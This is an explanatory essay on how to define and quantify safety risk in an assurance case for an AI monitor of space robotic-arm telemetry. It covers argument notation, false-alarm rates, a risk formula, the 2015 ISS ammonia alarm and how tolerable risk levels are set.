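# Defining safety risk in an assurance case for a system with a human operator

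## The monitoring system, the assurance case and the basic terms

A robotic arm used in human spaceflight continuously sends telemetry, measurements of its condition and movement, to a ground station. Operators there check the telemetry for behaviour that suggests a failure and decide what the arm does next. Engineers call such a system safety-critical. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, follows Knight in defining a safety-critical system as one whose failure could kill someone or destroy valuable property.

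The people responsible for a safety-critical system increasingly write an assurance case for it, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system has a stated property in a stated setting. An assurance case for safety is usually called a safety case. A safety case must define "safe" before it can show that the system is safe. This is hard when the system works through a human operator, because harm can start with the equipment, with the software that monitors it, or with a person who reacts badly to either.

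### The study

Two Canadian companies, MDA Space and Critical Systems Labs, have worked through this problem for an AI system that monitors an arm's telemetry. MDA Space builds space robots and has more than forty years of experience with robotics in orbit, and Critical Systems Labs assesses the safety of complex software. *Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics* (Gasperski, Diemert and colleagues, 2025) gave preliminary findings and was presented at a European Space Agency conference on 24 September 2025. *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry* (Casey, Naik and colleagues, 2025) followed from the same project in December and described how a structured argument was used to evaluate the monitor's safety risk. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, scheduled a talk by Casey, Naik and colleagues for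 12 February 2026 at its annual symposium in York.

Gasperski and colleagues draw the operation as a loop. The arm performs a manoeuvre and transmits telemetry. On the ground, the telemetry is analysed by fixed rules, by the AI monitor and manually by the operators. One display combines the results, the operators make their decision, and the arm performs the next manoeuvre. The AI monitor therefore affects safety, for better or worse, only through the operators who read the display.

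A tool that only reports can still be dangerous. *Product Service History for the Qualification of Safety-Critical Ground Segments* (Lesser and Arulsuthan, 2025) lists the display of time-critical telemetry to operators among the safety-critical functions of the ground software for Canadarm3, another MDA Space project. The same reasoning applies to any arm whose operators act on what the display shows them.

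AI can help with anomalies that are hard to describe in fixed rules, the traditional method of monitoring. Rules can still cover a lot. *NESTA*, a paper on the NASA Engineering Shuttle Telemetry Agent, describes a program that checked telemetry during ground processing of the Space Shuttle and alerted engineers whenever the data met a predefined condition. Engineers had written several hundred such rules, and the paper calls the design highly scalable. Gasperski and colleagues say that "if-then-else" monitoring is difficult to scale. Both can be true, because adding a rule for another subsystem is fairly easy, but a complex anomaly may show only in how several measurements drift together. Writing a rule for it requires an engineer who can already describe that pattern.

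In manual review, people miss subtle anomalies, and Gasperski and colleagues expect them to miss more in a demanding operational environment. They argue that AI does not tire, analyses data quickly and can use past examples to detect complex anomalies. They treat these as reasons to try the technology, and go on to ask how anyone would certify such a system, whether operators should trust it, and how it would affect the operators' own abilities.

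### Why the existing software standards do not settle it

Safety-related space software is normally certified against published standards. Gasperski and colleagues name two from NASA (NASA-STD-8719.13 and NPR 7150.2) and two from the European standards body for space (ECSS-E-ST-40C and ECSS-Q-ST-80C). In their judgement, as of September 2025, none of the four accounts for AI or machine learning.

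A talk at the same conference, *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025), explains where the mismatch comes from. Engineers of conventional software first specify what the software must do, then design, build and test it against that specification. With machine learning, an algorithm generates the model from training data. Nobody writes down the rule by which the model distinguishes a healthy joint from a failing one, so a reviewer has no rule to check the model against. Confidence then depends heavily on whether the testing was adequate.

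Machine learning also worsens an older problem with safety standards. Many follow what Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, calls the level of rigour approach, in which greater risk calls for more demanding engineering activities. The automotive standard ISO 26262, for example, treats formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification) as optional for less critical software and recommends it for more critical software. This approach uses the rigour of the process as a stand-in for the dependability of the product. Diemert, who also co-wrote the arm study, argues that a rigorous process is still necessary for AI but no longer sufficient, and that developers must explain in detail how their particular system achieves safety. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) takes a similar view of the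 "safety integrity levels" that functional safety standards use to select protective measures. It says that such simple rules can hardly carry over to machine learning, and that developers should instead argue that the measures they chose are sufficient in the given case.

The car industry has already moved in this direction. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, states that it cannot set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, and calls for a "project-specific assurance argument" instead. Joyce and colleagues recommend the specification to other industries, including space, as an interim solution.

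### Claim, argument and evidence

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) quotes a standard definition of what an assurance case contains. There are one or more claims about properties of the system, a body of evidence, and arguments that link the evidence to the claims. The authors must also state their assumptions and justify their choice of top-level claim. A miniature case for the arm, with invented figures, could run to three lines:

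- Claim: if a joint motor overheats, the operator will know in time to stop the arm.
- Argument: an overheating motor takes at least ten minutes to fail, and the monitor raises an alarm within one minute of receiving the first abnormal reading, which leaves the operator about nine minutes.
- Evidence: heat tests on the motor, and the monitor's alarm times on 200 recordings of overheating motors.

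People tend to leave out the middle line, the argument. A folder of test results is evidence without an argument, so each reader has to guess why the results matter. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats the argument as the defining feature of a safety case, which has to explain why the information in it gives sufficient assurance. A checklist of good practices does not include that explanation.

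Safety cases were developed in response to accidents. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) links them to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the loss of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, which killed 167 workers. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965. Early safety cases were prose reports, and some industries still write them that way. Long prose makes it hard to see which evidence supports which claim, and even harder to update the document as the system changes.

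Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Kelly developed in the 1990s, presents the argument as a diagram. The main claim, called a goal, sits at the top. A strategy below it describes how the claim divides into smaller ones, for instance one for each known danger. The smaller claims divide in turn until each is narrow enough for a single piece of evidence, called a solution, to support it directly. Context boxes at the side define the terms. Hawkins gives the example of a claim that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". Three context boxes attached to this claim define which pump it covers, what counts as routine use, and what "adequately safe" means.

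Diagrams of real assurance cases grow large. Millet, Diemert and colleagues describe a case with 509 nodes, which they call medium-sized, for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN.

### Doubts as part of the argument

A tidy diagram can still be wrong, and the people who drew it may not notice. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found its safety case riddled with errors and practically useless. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) treats confirmation bias as the underlying fault. Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after thirty years of successful flying, and looked for documents that supported this assumption.

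Eliminative argumentation is a variant of GSN meant to counter this bias by writing the doubts into the diagram. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as the "absence of doubt", so confidence in a claim rises as reasons to disbelieve it are eliminated. Each stated reason is called a defeater. It usually begins with "unless" or "but", and it can attack three things. The overheating motor can illustrate all three.

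A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false. For example, the operator will know in time *unless the operator has stopped reading the monitor's alarms*. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. The monitor was quick on all 200 recordings, *but they came from a motor on a test bench, and the one in orbit behaves differently*. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is correct. Even if the motor lasts ten minutes and the monitor raises its alarm within one minute of receiving the data, the operator could still hear too late *if the data reach the ground late*. This doubt is easy to miss because every figure in the argument is correct.

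The people writing the case then have to answer each defeater with further claims or evidence, and readers may raise new defeaters against those answers. Diemert and colleagues illustrate this with a forecast of snow in Vancouver. One doubt is that the air will hold too little moisture. They answer it by pointing to a storm over the Pacific, but the wind may change or the storm may fall short of the city. They offer evidence on both points, find a reason to distrust each piece of evidence, and have no further reply. They mark these last doubts as residual and leave them in the diagram, where anyone who has to act on the forecast can see them.

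One defeater that Casey and colleagues give from the arm study is that the operator may become desensitised to the AI's reports because too many are false alarms. They wrote the argument while the monitor was being developed, so that they could use an open doubt to decide what to work on next. Some doubts were still open in September 2025, when Gasperski and colleagues showed part of the diagram with a symbol for a reply still in progress.

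How much the method helps is disputed. Diemert and colleagues admit that a list of doubts replaces the question of whether the claims add up to safety with the question of whether the list is complete. Hawkins agrees that confirmation bias is a problem but thinks the field needs a better process for using its existing notations, not new ones. GSN also allows for doubt, and the working group that maintains the standard devotes a paper in its guidance to arguing against one's own case. Much of the writing in favour of eliminative argumentation comes from its inventors and from Critical Systems Labs, which sells an editor for such diagrams. Diemert discloses this interest in his dissertation. For the arm, the habit of looking for doubts probably matters more than the choice of notation. The doubt about desensitised operators is a good one in any format, and a case built only from the monitor's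 test scores would have had no obvious place for it.

### From anomaly to harm

Four words need fixed meanings before anyone can define risk.

Harm is what safety work exists to prevent. Trail of Bits' *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* describes safety as protecting human lives, the natural environment or assets, while Diemert emphasizes severe injury and loss of life. A collision that wrecks a robotic arm and hurts nobody is harm on the broad reading, but on a narrow one it might count only as an expensive failure.

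A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm. In Diemert's account, a hazard becomes an accident if it occurs under the wrong circumstances and nobody mitigates it. For example, an arm that cannot brake reliably is a hazard, but whether it hurts anyone depends on where it is moving, who is nearby and how soon an operator notices.

An anomaly is behaviour of the monitored equipment that differs from what is expected and may, but does not always, signal a failure. A motor that appears to draw too much current could have a failing bearing, which is developing into a hazard, or it could be working normally and have a faulty current sensor. Some hazards produce no anomaly. For example, an arm can follow a badly planned path towards an astronaut while every reading is normal, so a telemetry monitor gives no protection against that kind of mistake.

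Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. A scratched panel and a punctured hull could be equally likely results of the same fault, but the punctured hull is the greater risk because it is more severe.

### What a monitor gets right and wrong

At any moment the equipment either has an anomaly or does not, and the monitor either raises an alarm or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

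| | Anomaly present | No anomaly present |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | True positive: a real problem reported | False positive: a false alarm |
| No alarm | False negative: a real problem missed | True negative: correct silence |

Two ratios summarise the table. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real anomalies that the monitor reports. Specificity is the share of normal cases in which it reports no anomaly.

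Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

Specificity = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives)

Neither recall nor specificity is very informative alone. A monitor that always sounds its alarm has perfect recall but zero specificity, and one that never sounds it has zero recall but perfect specificity. Gasperski and colleagues therefore ask for both high recall and few false positives.

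A monitor can score well on both recall and specificity and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that it examines 1,000 stretches of telemetry, ten of which contain an anomaly. It detects nine of the ten, a recall of 90%, and raises a false alarm on 50 of the 990 normal stretches, a specificity of about 95%. Of the 59 alarms the operator receives, 50 are false. These figures are invented, but the effect appears wherever real anomalies are rare. A monitor with good scores could therefore desensitise its operator, which is what worries Casey and colleagues.

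The table also covers only the monitor. A false negative causes no harm if a fixed rule or an alert operator catches the same anomaly. The operator may also dismiss a true positive, in which case the alarm has no benefit. A false positive can cause harm if the operator responds with an abrupt manoeuvre that a healthy arm did not need. Recall and specificity are therefore only inputs to an estimate of risk.

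### Why "safe" needs a definition of risk

Anything that does useful work near people carries some risk, so "safe" cannot mean free of all risk. An arm that never moves can't hit anyone, but astronauts would then have to do its work outside, which is also dangerous. Nor could anyone prove that a moving arm poses no risk. Hawkins points out that safety arguments are mostly inductive, meaning that evidence makes their claims probable but not certain, and no number of successful tests rules out an anomaly unlike all the earlier ones. Engineers therefore make weaker claims. *Safety cases for frontier AI* uses the phrase "safe enough in a given operational context", and the insulin pump in Hawkins's example is adequately safe once its makers have reduced the risk from every hazard as low as reasonably practicable, which is one of several standards for deciding what is tolerable. Gasperski and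 colleagues' guiding principle is that adding the AI monitor should reduce safety risk relative to the same system without it. None of these phrases defines risk. If risk covers only missed anomalies, a monitor that catches more of them will count as an improvement even if it provokes operators into dangerous reactions. A definition such as "the combined likelihood and severity of unmitigated anomalies or harmful operator actions" includes those reactions. Even a reviewer who knows exactly how much risk remains still needs a tolerable level to compare it with before calling the arm safe.

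## Writing the definition of safety risk

Most standards define risk in nearly the same words. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, is a guide for people who draft safety standards. It defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". The automotive standard ISO 26262 uses the same definition word for word, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). The EU AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, only adds the word "an" before "occurrence". The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, also combines severity with probability, but applies both to a "mishap", an unintended event that causes injury, damage or loss.

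NASA's risk management requirements, NPR 8000.4, instead describe risk as a set of scenarios, each with a likelihood and consequences. The consequences can concern safety, technical performance, cost or schedule.

Guide 51 treats the operator mainly as a protector. A note to the definition breaks probability down into exposure to the danger, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. An operator can avoid or limit harm by, for example, noticing a failing joint and stopping the arm. Guide 51 also treats people as a source of harm through "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but could have predicted. But an operator who brakes a healthy arm hard because the display shows a fault is not misusing anything. The clause closest to this case comes later and warns against reducing one risk in a way that creates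 another intolerable one. A careful analyst would count the resulting accident, since the definition covers harm from any cause, but it would be easy to overlook when studying a device meant to prevent accidents.

A definition written for the arm, "the combined likelihood and severity of unmitigated anomalies or harmful operator actions", makes such an accident harder to overlook. It is narrower than the Guide 51 definition because it excludes harm caused by neither an anomaly nor an operator's action, such as when an astronaut drifts into a healthy, correctly driven arm. This omission does not affect a comparison of the arm with and without the AI monitor, because the monitor has no effect on collisions like this. Anyone who claims that the arm is safe in absolute terms must include them.

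The arm's definition also uses the likelihood of an unmitigated anomaly, whereas Guide 51 uses the likelihood of harm. Many unmitigated anomalies hurt nobody. A missed bearing fault, for example, may matter only if an astronaut is within reach when the joint seizes. The definition therefore has to account for the chance that harm follows, and the simplest way is to include it in severity, taken as the average harm over all the ways the event can turn out, including the harmless ones. The alternative is to use the worst case, as in a method from the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) that ranks the severity of the worst-case outcomes of "unmitigated unsafe conditions". People can agree on a worst case more easily than on an average, and it errs towards caution. But a monitor whose late alarms still let operators slow the arm before a collision would get no credit for doing so, because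 the worst case would not change.

### When an anomaly counts as mitigated

The Department of Defense calls any action a mitigation measure if it eliminates a hazard or makes a mishap less likely or less severe. By that standard, putting a warning on a screen is mitigation, though a weak form. The Department ranks warning devices fourth of five, below eliminating the hazard, altering the design and adding engineered safeguards, and above only signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

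For the arm, an anomaly could count as mitigated when the alarm appears, when the operator chooses the right response, or when the arm reaches a state in which the anomaly can no longer cause harm. The team that builds the monitor can measure whether an alarm appears without involving operators, which is an advantage in early testing, but this definition would count an ignored alarm as a success. The second definition avoids that problem, but a correct command can still arrive too late. Only the third depends on whether the anomaly can still cause harm. It is also the hardest to test, because testers need evidence about the operator and the arm as well as the software.

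We can calculate the operator's deadline by working backwards from the harm. The overheating motor lasts at least ten minutes after the first abnormal reading. If telemetry takes half a minute to reach the ground, the monitor needs one minute to raise its alarm, and a stop command needs one minute to take effect, the operator has seven and a half minutes to notice the alarm, believe it and act.

Each type of anomaly needs its own deadline, because a worn bearing may leave weeks to respond and a slipping brake only seconds. A single deadline would be easier to write into a test plan, but it would be wrong for nearly every anomaly. Each type also needs its own safe state, since stopping the arm does not help much if an astronaut is standing on the end of it and needs to get back inside.

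A late response can still reduce harm, for instance when the arm touches a panel slowly instead of at full speed. The anomaly is still unmitigated because harm occurred, but the late response lowers the severity.

### Whether doing nothing is an action

An operator who has seen forty false alarms in a week might ignore the monitor's report of a real fault. In ordinary speech, this is a failure to act. An analyst might still classify it as a harmful operator action, because the monitor reported the fault correctly and the remedy is to change the operator's training, workload or display.

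When an operator ignores an alarm about a real anomaly, the event already counts as an unmitigated anomaly, because nobody dealt with the fault in time. It would count the same way if the monitor had missed the fault. If the operator's failure to respond also counts as an action, the total includes the same event twice.

A definition that excludes all omissions is too narrow. For example, an operator busy with a false alarm may forget to pause a healthy arm before an astronaut crosses its path. A badly tuned monitor could cause this kind of accident, but the first half of the definition doesn't cover it because there is no anomaly, and the second half doesn't cover it if an omission never counts as an action. A workable rule is to count failing to take a required step as an action only when no real anomaly contributed to the harm.

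*Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) distinguishes epistemic actions, which gather information, from operational actions, which change the vehicle's configuration or commit the crew to a consequential response. Epistemic actions, such as calling up another sensor reading, can usually do harm only by using up time, which the deadline already accounts for. The definition can therefore limit "operator action" to operational actions, which leaves fewer actions to analyse.

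### Who or what can be harmed

The definition has to say whether safety risk covers harm to the crew around the arm, the station it works on, and the mission it is part of. Guide 51's definition of harm includes injury to people and damage to property or the environment. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, writes that safety has traditionally been concerned first with physical health and then with property, and that psychological health and the environment are more recent additions.

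If the definition counts only harm to the crew, nobody can trade an astronaut's safety against a saving on hardware. But a collision that punctures an empty module endangers people later, and an arm that can no longer move may be needed in the next emergency. Even someone who cares only about people therefore has reason to include damage to the station and the arm. Injuries and damage then need a common scale. The Department of Defense's severity table provides one, but it classes both a death and a loss of $10 million or more as "Catastrophic", so losing an arm worth that much with nobody hurt ranks the same as a death.

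Mission losses are harder to classify, but it seems better to keep them out of safety risk and report them next to it. A pause to investigate a false alarm uses paid time, and NASA's rules would let it count as a consequence. But if lost time were harm, almost every false alarm would lead to a harmful operator action, and the category would lose its meaning. Worse, saving many hours of work could offset a small increase in danger to the crew. When a delay endangers people, as when a spacewalk runs long, that danger still counts towards safety risk.

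Total risk can also fall while one group's risk rises. Koopman (2024) asks whether the usual definition of risk is "broken" for this reason. He points out that 11 of the San Francisco Fire Department's 74 robotaxi incidents were in the Tenderloin, an economically distressed district. On a space station, an AI monitor that prompts more emergency stops might protect the arm's joints but jolt an astronaut riding on it outside. The chapter *Definitions and Terminology* allows for such differences by restricting a risk to a stated group, such as people who live within ten miles of a plant. For the arm, the risk to astronauts outside should be stated separately.

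Some harms may not fit any scale. KASTEL's *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* points out that the AI Act's definition implies that risk can be quantified. Yet the Act also refers to risks to fundamental rights, which call for a qualitative judgement. The arm's definition avoids most of this difficulty because physical injury and damage are comparatively easy to grade.

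### Per hour, per session or per mission

"Likelihood" means little without a time period. The first edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51 used the phrase "probable rate of occurrence", and a rate requires a unit of time. The 1999 edition, quoted in Electropedia's *risk* (2013) entry, no longer uses the word "rate". The EU's 2023 product safety regulation, as given in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* entry, also refers to probability without giving a period. The Department of Defense does give one, grading an event by how often it will occur "in the life of an item".

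A session, meaning one planned period of arm operations, is a better unit than an hour because the arm sits idle for long stretches and the danger comes when it moves. Operators also work in sessions, and alarms and mistakes are easy to count by session. Hours suit equipment that runs all the time, and they make it easy to compare operations. Managers approve missions, so the final figure should cover a mission.

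A risk that seems remote to an operator in a single session can be serious over a whole programme. If each session has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident and the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one accident in 200 sessions is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%.

The choice of unit can determine whether the monitor appears to raise or lower risk. Suppose that it cuts the risk per session by a third, but operators run twice as many sessions because they no longer have to do much of the manual review. The risk per mission is then two-thirds of the original figure times two, an increase of a third. The extra sessions may well be worth it, but readers would not see the increase if the case included only the risk per session. Calculating the risk per session, then reporting it with the number of sessions and the risk per mission, avoids this problem.

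### The formula

With these choices made, the definition translates into a sum:

Safety risk = Σᵢ (fᵢ × uᵢ × sᵢ) + Σⱼ (gⱼ × hⱼ × tⱼ)

The left-hand sum, the anomaly sum, runs over types of anomaly. For each type, f is how often it occurs per session, u is the chance that it goes unmitigated, and s is the average severity of the harm when it does. The right-hand sum, the action sum, runs over types of occasion on which the operator might act, such as a false alarm or a routine command. For each type, g is how often it arises per session, h is the chance of a harmful action, and t is the average severity of the resulting harm.

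The total is an expected value, the average harm per session over a very large number of sessions. *Definitions and Terminology* traces this idea of risk to a paper that Abraham De Moivre published with the Royal Society in 1711. The same chapter measures severity in "agreed units", such as fatalities, severe injuries or replacement cost. The formula needs such units because a broken wrist and a bent panel can be added together only after each is given a value in the same unit.

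Expected values add even when the events influence one another, so the formula does not require anomalies and operator errors to be independent. The terms can still depend on one another. A more sensitive monitor catches more real faults, which lowers u. It may also produce more false alarms, which raises g, and if operators learn to ignore the screen because of those false alarms, u goes back up. The effect of the operator desensitisation that Casey and colleagues worry about therefore appears in the anomaly sum, even though false alarms cause it.

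### Counting each accident once

Suppose a brake in the arm really is slipping. The monitor reports it, and the operator, hoping to take the load off the joint, commands a quick return to the resting position. The brake gives way under the strain and the arm hits a panel. The collision is an unmitigated anomaly, because nobody dealt with the brake in time. It is also a harmful operator action, because the command made things worse. If the analyst enters the collision in both sums, the damage is counted twice.

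This error makes a monitor that catches more faults look worse than it is. A real fault is counted twice when somebody notices it and then handles it badly, and a monitor that catches more faults produces more of these cases. A real fault that nobody notices is counted only once, because nobody responds to it.

The definition can avoid this problem by counting every accident exactly once. The anomaly sum can cover every accident to which a real anomaly contributed, even if the operator made it worse, and the action sum can cover the rest. Gasperski and colleagues divide their argument the same way, into a case where an anomaly is present and a case where none is. This division is also fairly easy to apply, because engineers can usually establish after an accident whether the equipment was faulty. If two anomalies contributed, the accident can go under the one that began first.

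One could instead put every accident that involves an operator's mistake into the action sum. People who train operators would like that, since it collects all the mistakes in one place. The analyst would then have to decide, for each accident, whether the fault or the command was to blame, and in the case of the slipping brake both were. A better way to give the trainers their figure is to split each entry in the anomaly sum:

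u × s = (chance that nobody acts in time × severity in that case) + (chance of a wrong action × severity in that case)

The two severities should have separate estimates because a wrong action can have almost no effect, or it can turn a fault that would have scratched a panel into one that punctures a hull.

### The ammonia alarm of January 2015

An incident on the International Space Station shows where the wording is still imprecise. On 14 January 2015, an alarm warned of a toxic atmosphere, indicating that ammonia might be leaking into the cabin through a heat exchanger in the Node 2 module. Lopez-Francos and colleagues recount that software shut off ventilation and the crew isolated themselves in the Russian segment. Flight controllers saw none of the other signs that a real leak should produce. They traced the alarm to a false indication from a data-handling unit, which they cleared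 by switching the unit off and on. Air measurements found no ammonia.

Whether the evacuation was a harmful operator action depends on what the definition counts as harm. The crew lost working time, so the evacuation was harmful if lost mission time counts. It was not harmful if only injury to the crew or damage to the station or the arm counts, because neither occurred. If an astronaut had broken a wrist in a hatch on the way, the evacuation would have caused an injury, even though the decision to leave would have been just as sensible.

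The risk calculation has to include the injury because it would be a result of the false alarm. Excluding it because everyone followed the rules would understate the harm that false alarms do. "Harmful" should therefore describe the result of an action without judging the person who took it. The assurance case should state this explicitly, because operators who read "harmful operator action" as an accusation may be slower to report what they did.

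A single harmless evacuation is also weak evidence for or against the rule that makes crews leave at once. Every evacuation leaves equipment unattended for a while and carries a small chance of injury. That chance is h in the action sum, and it is above zero even though nothing went wrong in 2015. But the rule lowers u for real leaks, where a crew that waited for confirmation could die. The rule is worth having if it reduces the anomaly sum by more than it increases the action sum.

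In this incident, the cooling system was healthy but the data unit was not, so whether there was an anomaly depends on whether the unit counts as monitored equipment. If it does, the anomaly was real and the alarm misidentified it. If the unit is only part of the monitoring, there was no anomaly and the alarm was false. The choice doesn't affect the total risk, as long as each accident counts once, but it changes the monitor's recall and specificity because the same alarm could be recorded as a detection or an error. The arm's case needs to list which sensors and data units count as monitored equipment before anyone scores the monitor.

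Safety risk is the expected harm per session to the crew, the station and the arm from two sources. The first is real anomalies that do not reach a safe state before their deadline, whoever or whatever is at fault. The second is operational actions or omissions by the operator that cause harm when no real anomaly contributed. This definition is longer and clumsier than the one-line version, but it gives two analysts with the same accident reports a fair chance of reaching the same total.

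### Objections to combining likelihood and severity

Some risk analysts think it is a mistake to merge likelihood and severity. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick made the best-known case against it in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They defined risk as a set of triplets, each giving a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Multiplying the last two and adding up the results, they argued, equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. If a death counts as much as 1,000 sprained wrists, one death in 10,000 sessions adds as much to the total as one sprained wrist in ten sessions, though few people would feel the same about both.

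An assurance case can keep this information by publishing the formula's entries, each of which is already a triplet, along with the total. It can also report a profile, which gives the expected number of accidents in each severity class. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) lists "severity potential" as a separate dimension of Waymo's criteria for its driverless cars.

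A profile works best when it counts accidents of a given severity or worse. Suppose that the operation without the AI monitor would have two deaths and five minor injuries in 10,000 sessions, and with it one death and six minor injuries. Class by class, the monitor seems to make minor injuries worse. Counted cumulatively, deaths fall from two to one and injuries of any kind stay at seven, so the monitor has turned a death into a minor injury. There is a useful mathematical fact behind this. If F₁ is the number of accidents in the mildest class or worse, F₂ the number in the next class or worse, and so on, and the classes have weights w₁, w₂ and upwards, then

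total risk = w₁F₁ + (w₂ − w₁)F₂ + (w₃ − w₂)F₃ + …

Every bracket is positive as long as worse harm has a greater weight. So if one system does at least as well as another at every level of harm, and better at one, it has the lower total whatever the exact weights, and nobody has to decide how many wrist injuries are equivalent to a death. If the profiles cross, with each system doing better at some levels, somebody has to make that judgment, but the reader can at least see that it was made.

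In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a rating to each combination of severity and probability, can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. The Department of Defense's matrix does this. It rates an event with less than a one-in-a-million chance of costing $900,000 as Medium ("Improbable" and "Marginal"), although the expected loss is under a dollar. It rates an event that costs $90,000 and is "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item" as Low ("Occasional" and "Negligible"), although the expected loss would be $180 even if that phrase meant a chance of only 1 in 500. Gregorian and Yoo, in *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), also criticise risk matrices for reducing a problem to categories, and fault traditional methods for concentrating on component failures instead of the hazards that precede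 them.

Cox's argument is a good reason to distrust the matrix but not the formula, since he used expected losses to show that the matrix's ratings were wrong. The Department itself prefers quantitative data where they exist and allows programmes to tailor the matrix with approval. A matrix can still help a team decide which hazards to study first, but it is too coarse to show that the AI monitor reduces risk. If the monitor halved the chance of a collision, the collision might well stay in the same cell.

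The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven argues that a probability expresses someone's judgement given what they know, but does not show how much they know. Two teams might both put the chance that an operator brakes a healthy arm too hard at 1 in 100, even though one team watched operators handle 2,000 false alarms in a simulator and the other guessed. Aven therefore defines risk through consequences and the uncertainty about them, with probability as one way of describing the uncertainty. Habli takes a related position. He accepts that risk is technically the product of likelihood and severity, but calls it a "social construct" that depends on things that are difficult to quantify, including how users will interact with an AI tool.

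This objection matters most for the arm, because h, the chance of a harmful action, is a quantity of this kind. The practical reply is to give each estimate a range and a stated basis, and to check whether the conclusion holds across the range. If the monitor reduces risk when h is 1 in 1,000 but increases it when h is 1 in 50, and nobody can say which is closer, then the claim that the monitor reduces risk is not yet supported. An assurance case can record that as an open defeater, whereas a single total would hide it.

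Trail of Bits warns that methods developed for random hardware failures do not suit AI systems, whose failures are systematic. A model that cannot recognise a certain drift in joint temperature will probably miss it every time, even if its average recall is 90%. The analyst can account for this by giving the drift its own entry in the formula, with u close to 1 unless a rule or an operator catches it. A drift that nobody has thought of will have no entry. Kaplan and Garrick suggested adding a last scenario for everything not on the list. The assurance case should mark the frequency of that scenario as a guess.

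## Deciding how much risk is tolerable

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". Studying the arm can't establish that level, because the level depends on why the arm is being used. If two missions flew identical arms with the same expected harm per session, one to repair a leak and the other to film an advertisement, the risk might be tolerable only for the repair, and only that mission would then be safe.

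Guide 51 also discourages describing products as "safe", since readers may take the word as a guarantee. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* likewise prefers "has acceptable safety" to "safe".

### Tolerable and broadly acceptable

Guide 51 treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, but British regulators do not. Their distinction goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 its chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. In the document that followed, HSE described its use of "tolerable" as new. In HSE's sense, people tolerate a risk when they live with it to gain some benefit but keep it under review and reduce it further where they can. They accept a risk when they no longer think it worth much attention.

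HSE therefore divides risks into three regions, and the argument that a company has to make depends on the region. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that could have major chemical accidents, sets out the requirements:

- Intolerable: the company must reduce the risk almost irrespective of cost.
- Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP): the company must show that it has reduced this particular risk far enough, in more detail the greater the risk.
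- Broadly acceptable: the company may rely on codes, standards and established good practice, if these are up to date and relevant.

The AI monitor would have difficulty meeting the last condition even if its risk were tiny. The space software standards that Gasperski and colleagues reviewed do not account for machine learning, so there is little established practice to rely on.

### Who sets the level and who bears the risk

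Standards disagree about who decides how much risk is tolerable. The automotive standard ISO 26262 appeals to "valid societal moral concepts" but doesn't say who determines them. The US Department of Defense gives the decision to a named official or body, which may accept an unmitigated risk when the armed forces urgently need the equipment. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, lets whoever writes the safety case define "safe". This is convenient, but it means a company can meet its own definition by weakening it.

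Layfield wanted public opinion to underlie the evaluation of risk. HSE consulted widely before it extended its framework beyond nuclear power in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It received over 150 responses, many on behalf of several interested parties. The respondents were a broader group than one company's safety board, but still not the public at large.

The astronauts near the arm bear most of the physical risk, while the operators on the ground bear none. NASA's risk management requirements call for formal consent from the people who would bear a risk to human safety, or from someone who speaks for them, before managers accept it. The companies that build and assess the monitor can propose a tolerable level of risk, but the space agency and the crew's representatives should have to agree to it.

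Consent may also justify a higher level of risk. Clothier, Denney and Pai, in *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations*, say that the main concern with drones is the risk to people not involved in the flight. By contrast, everyone within reach of the arm has chosen to go into space. But accepting the dangers of a rocket launch doesn't mean accepting a badly tuned monitor, and an astronaut can't meaningfully consent to one without knowing how often it is wrong.

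### A fixed limit

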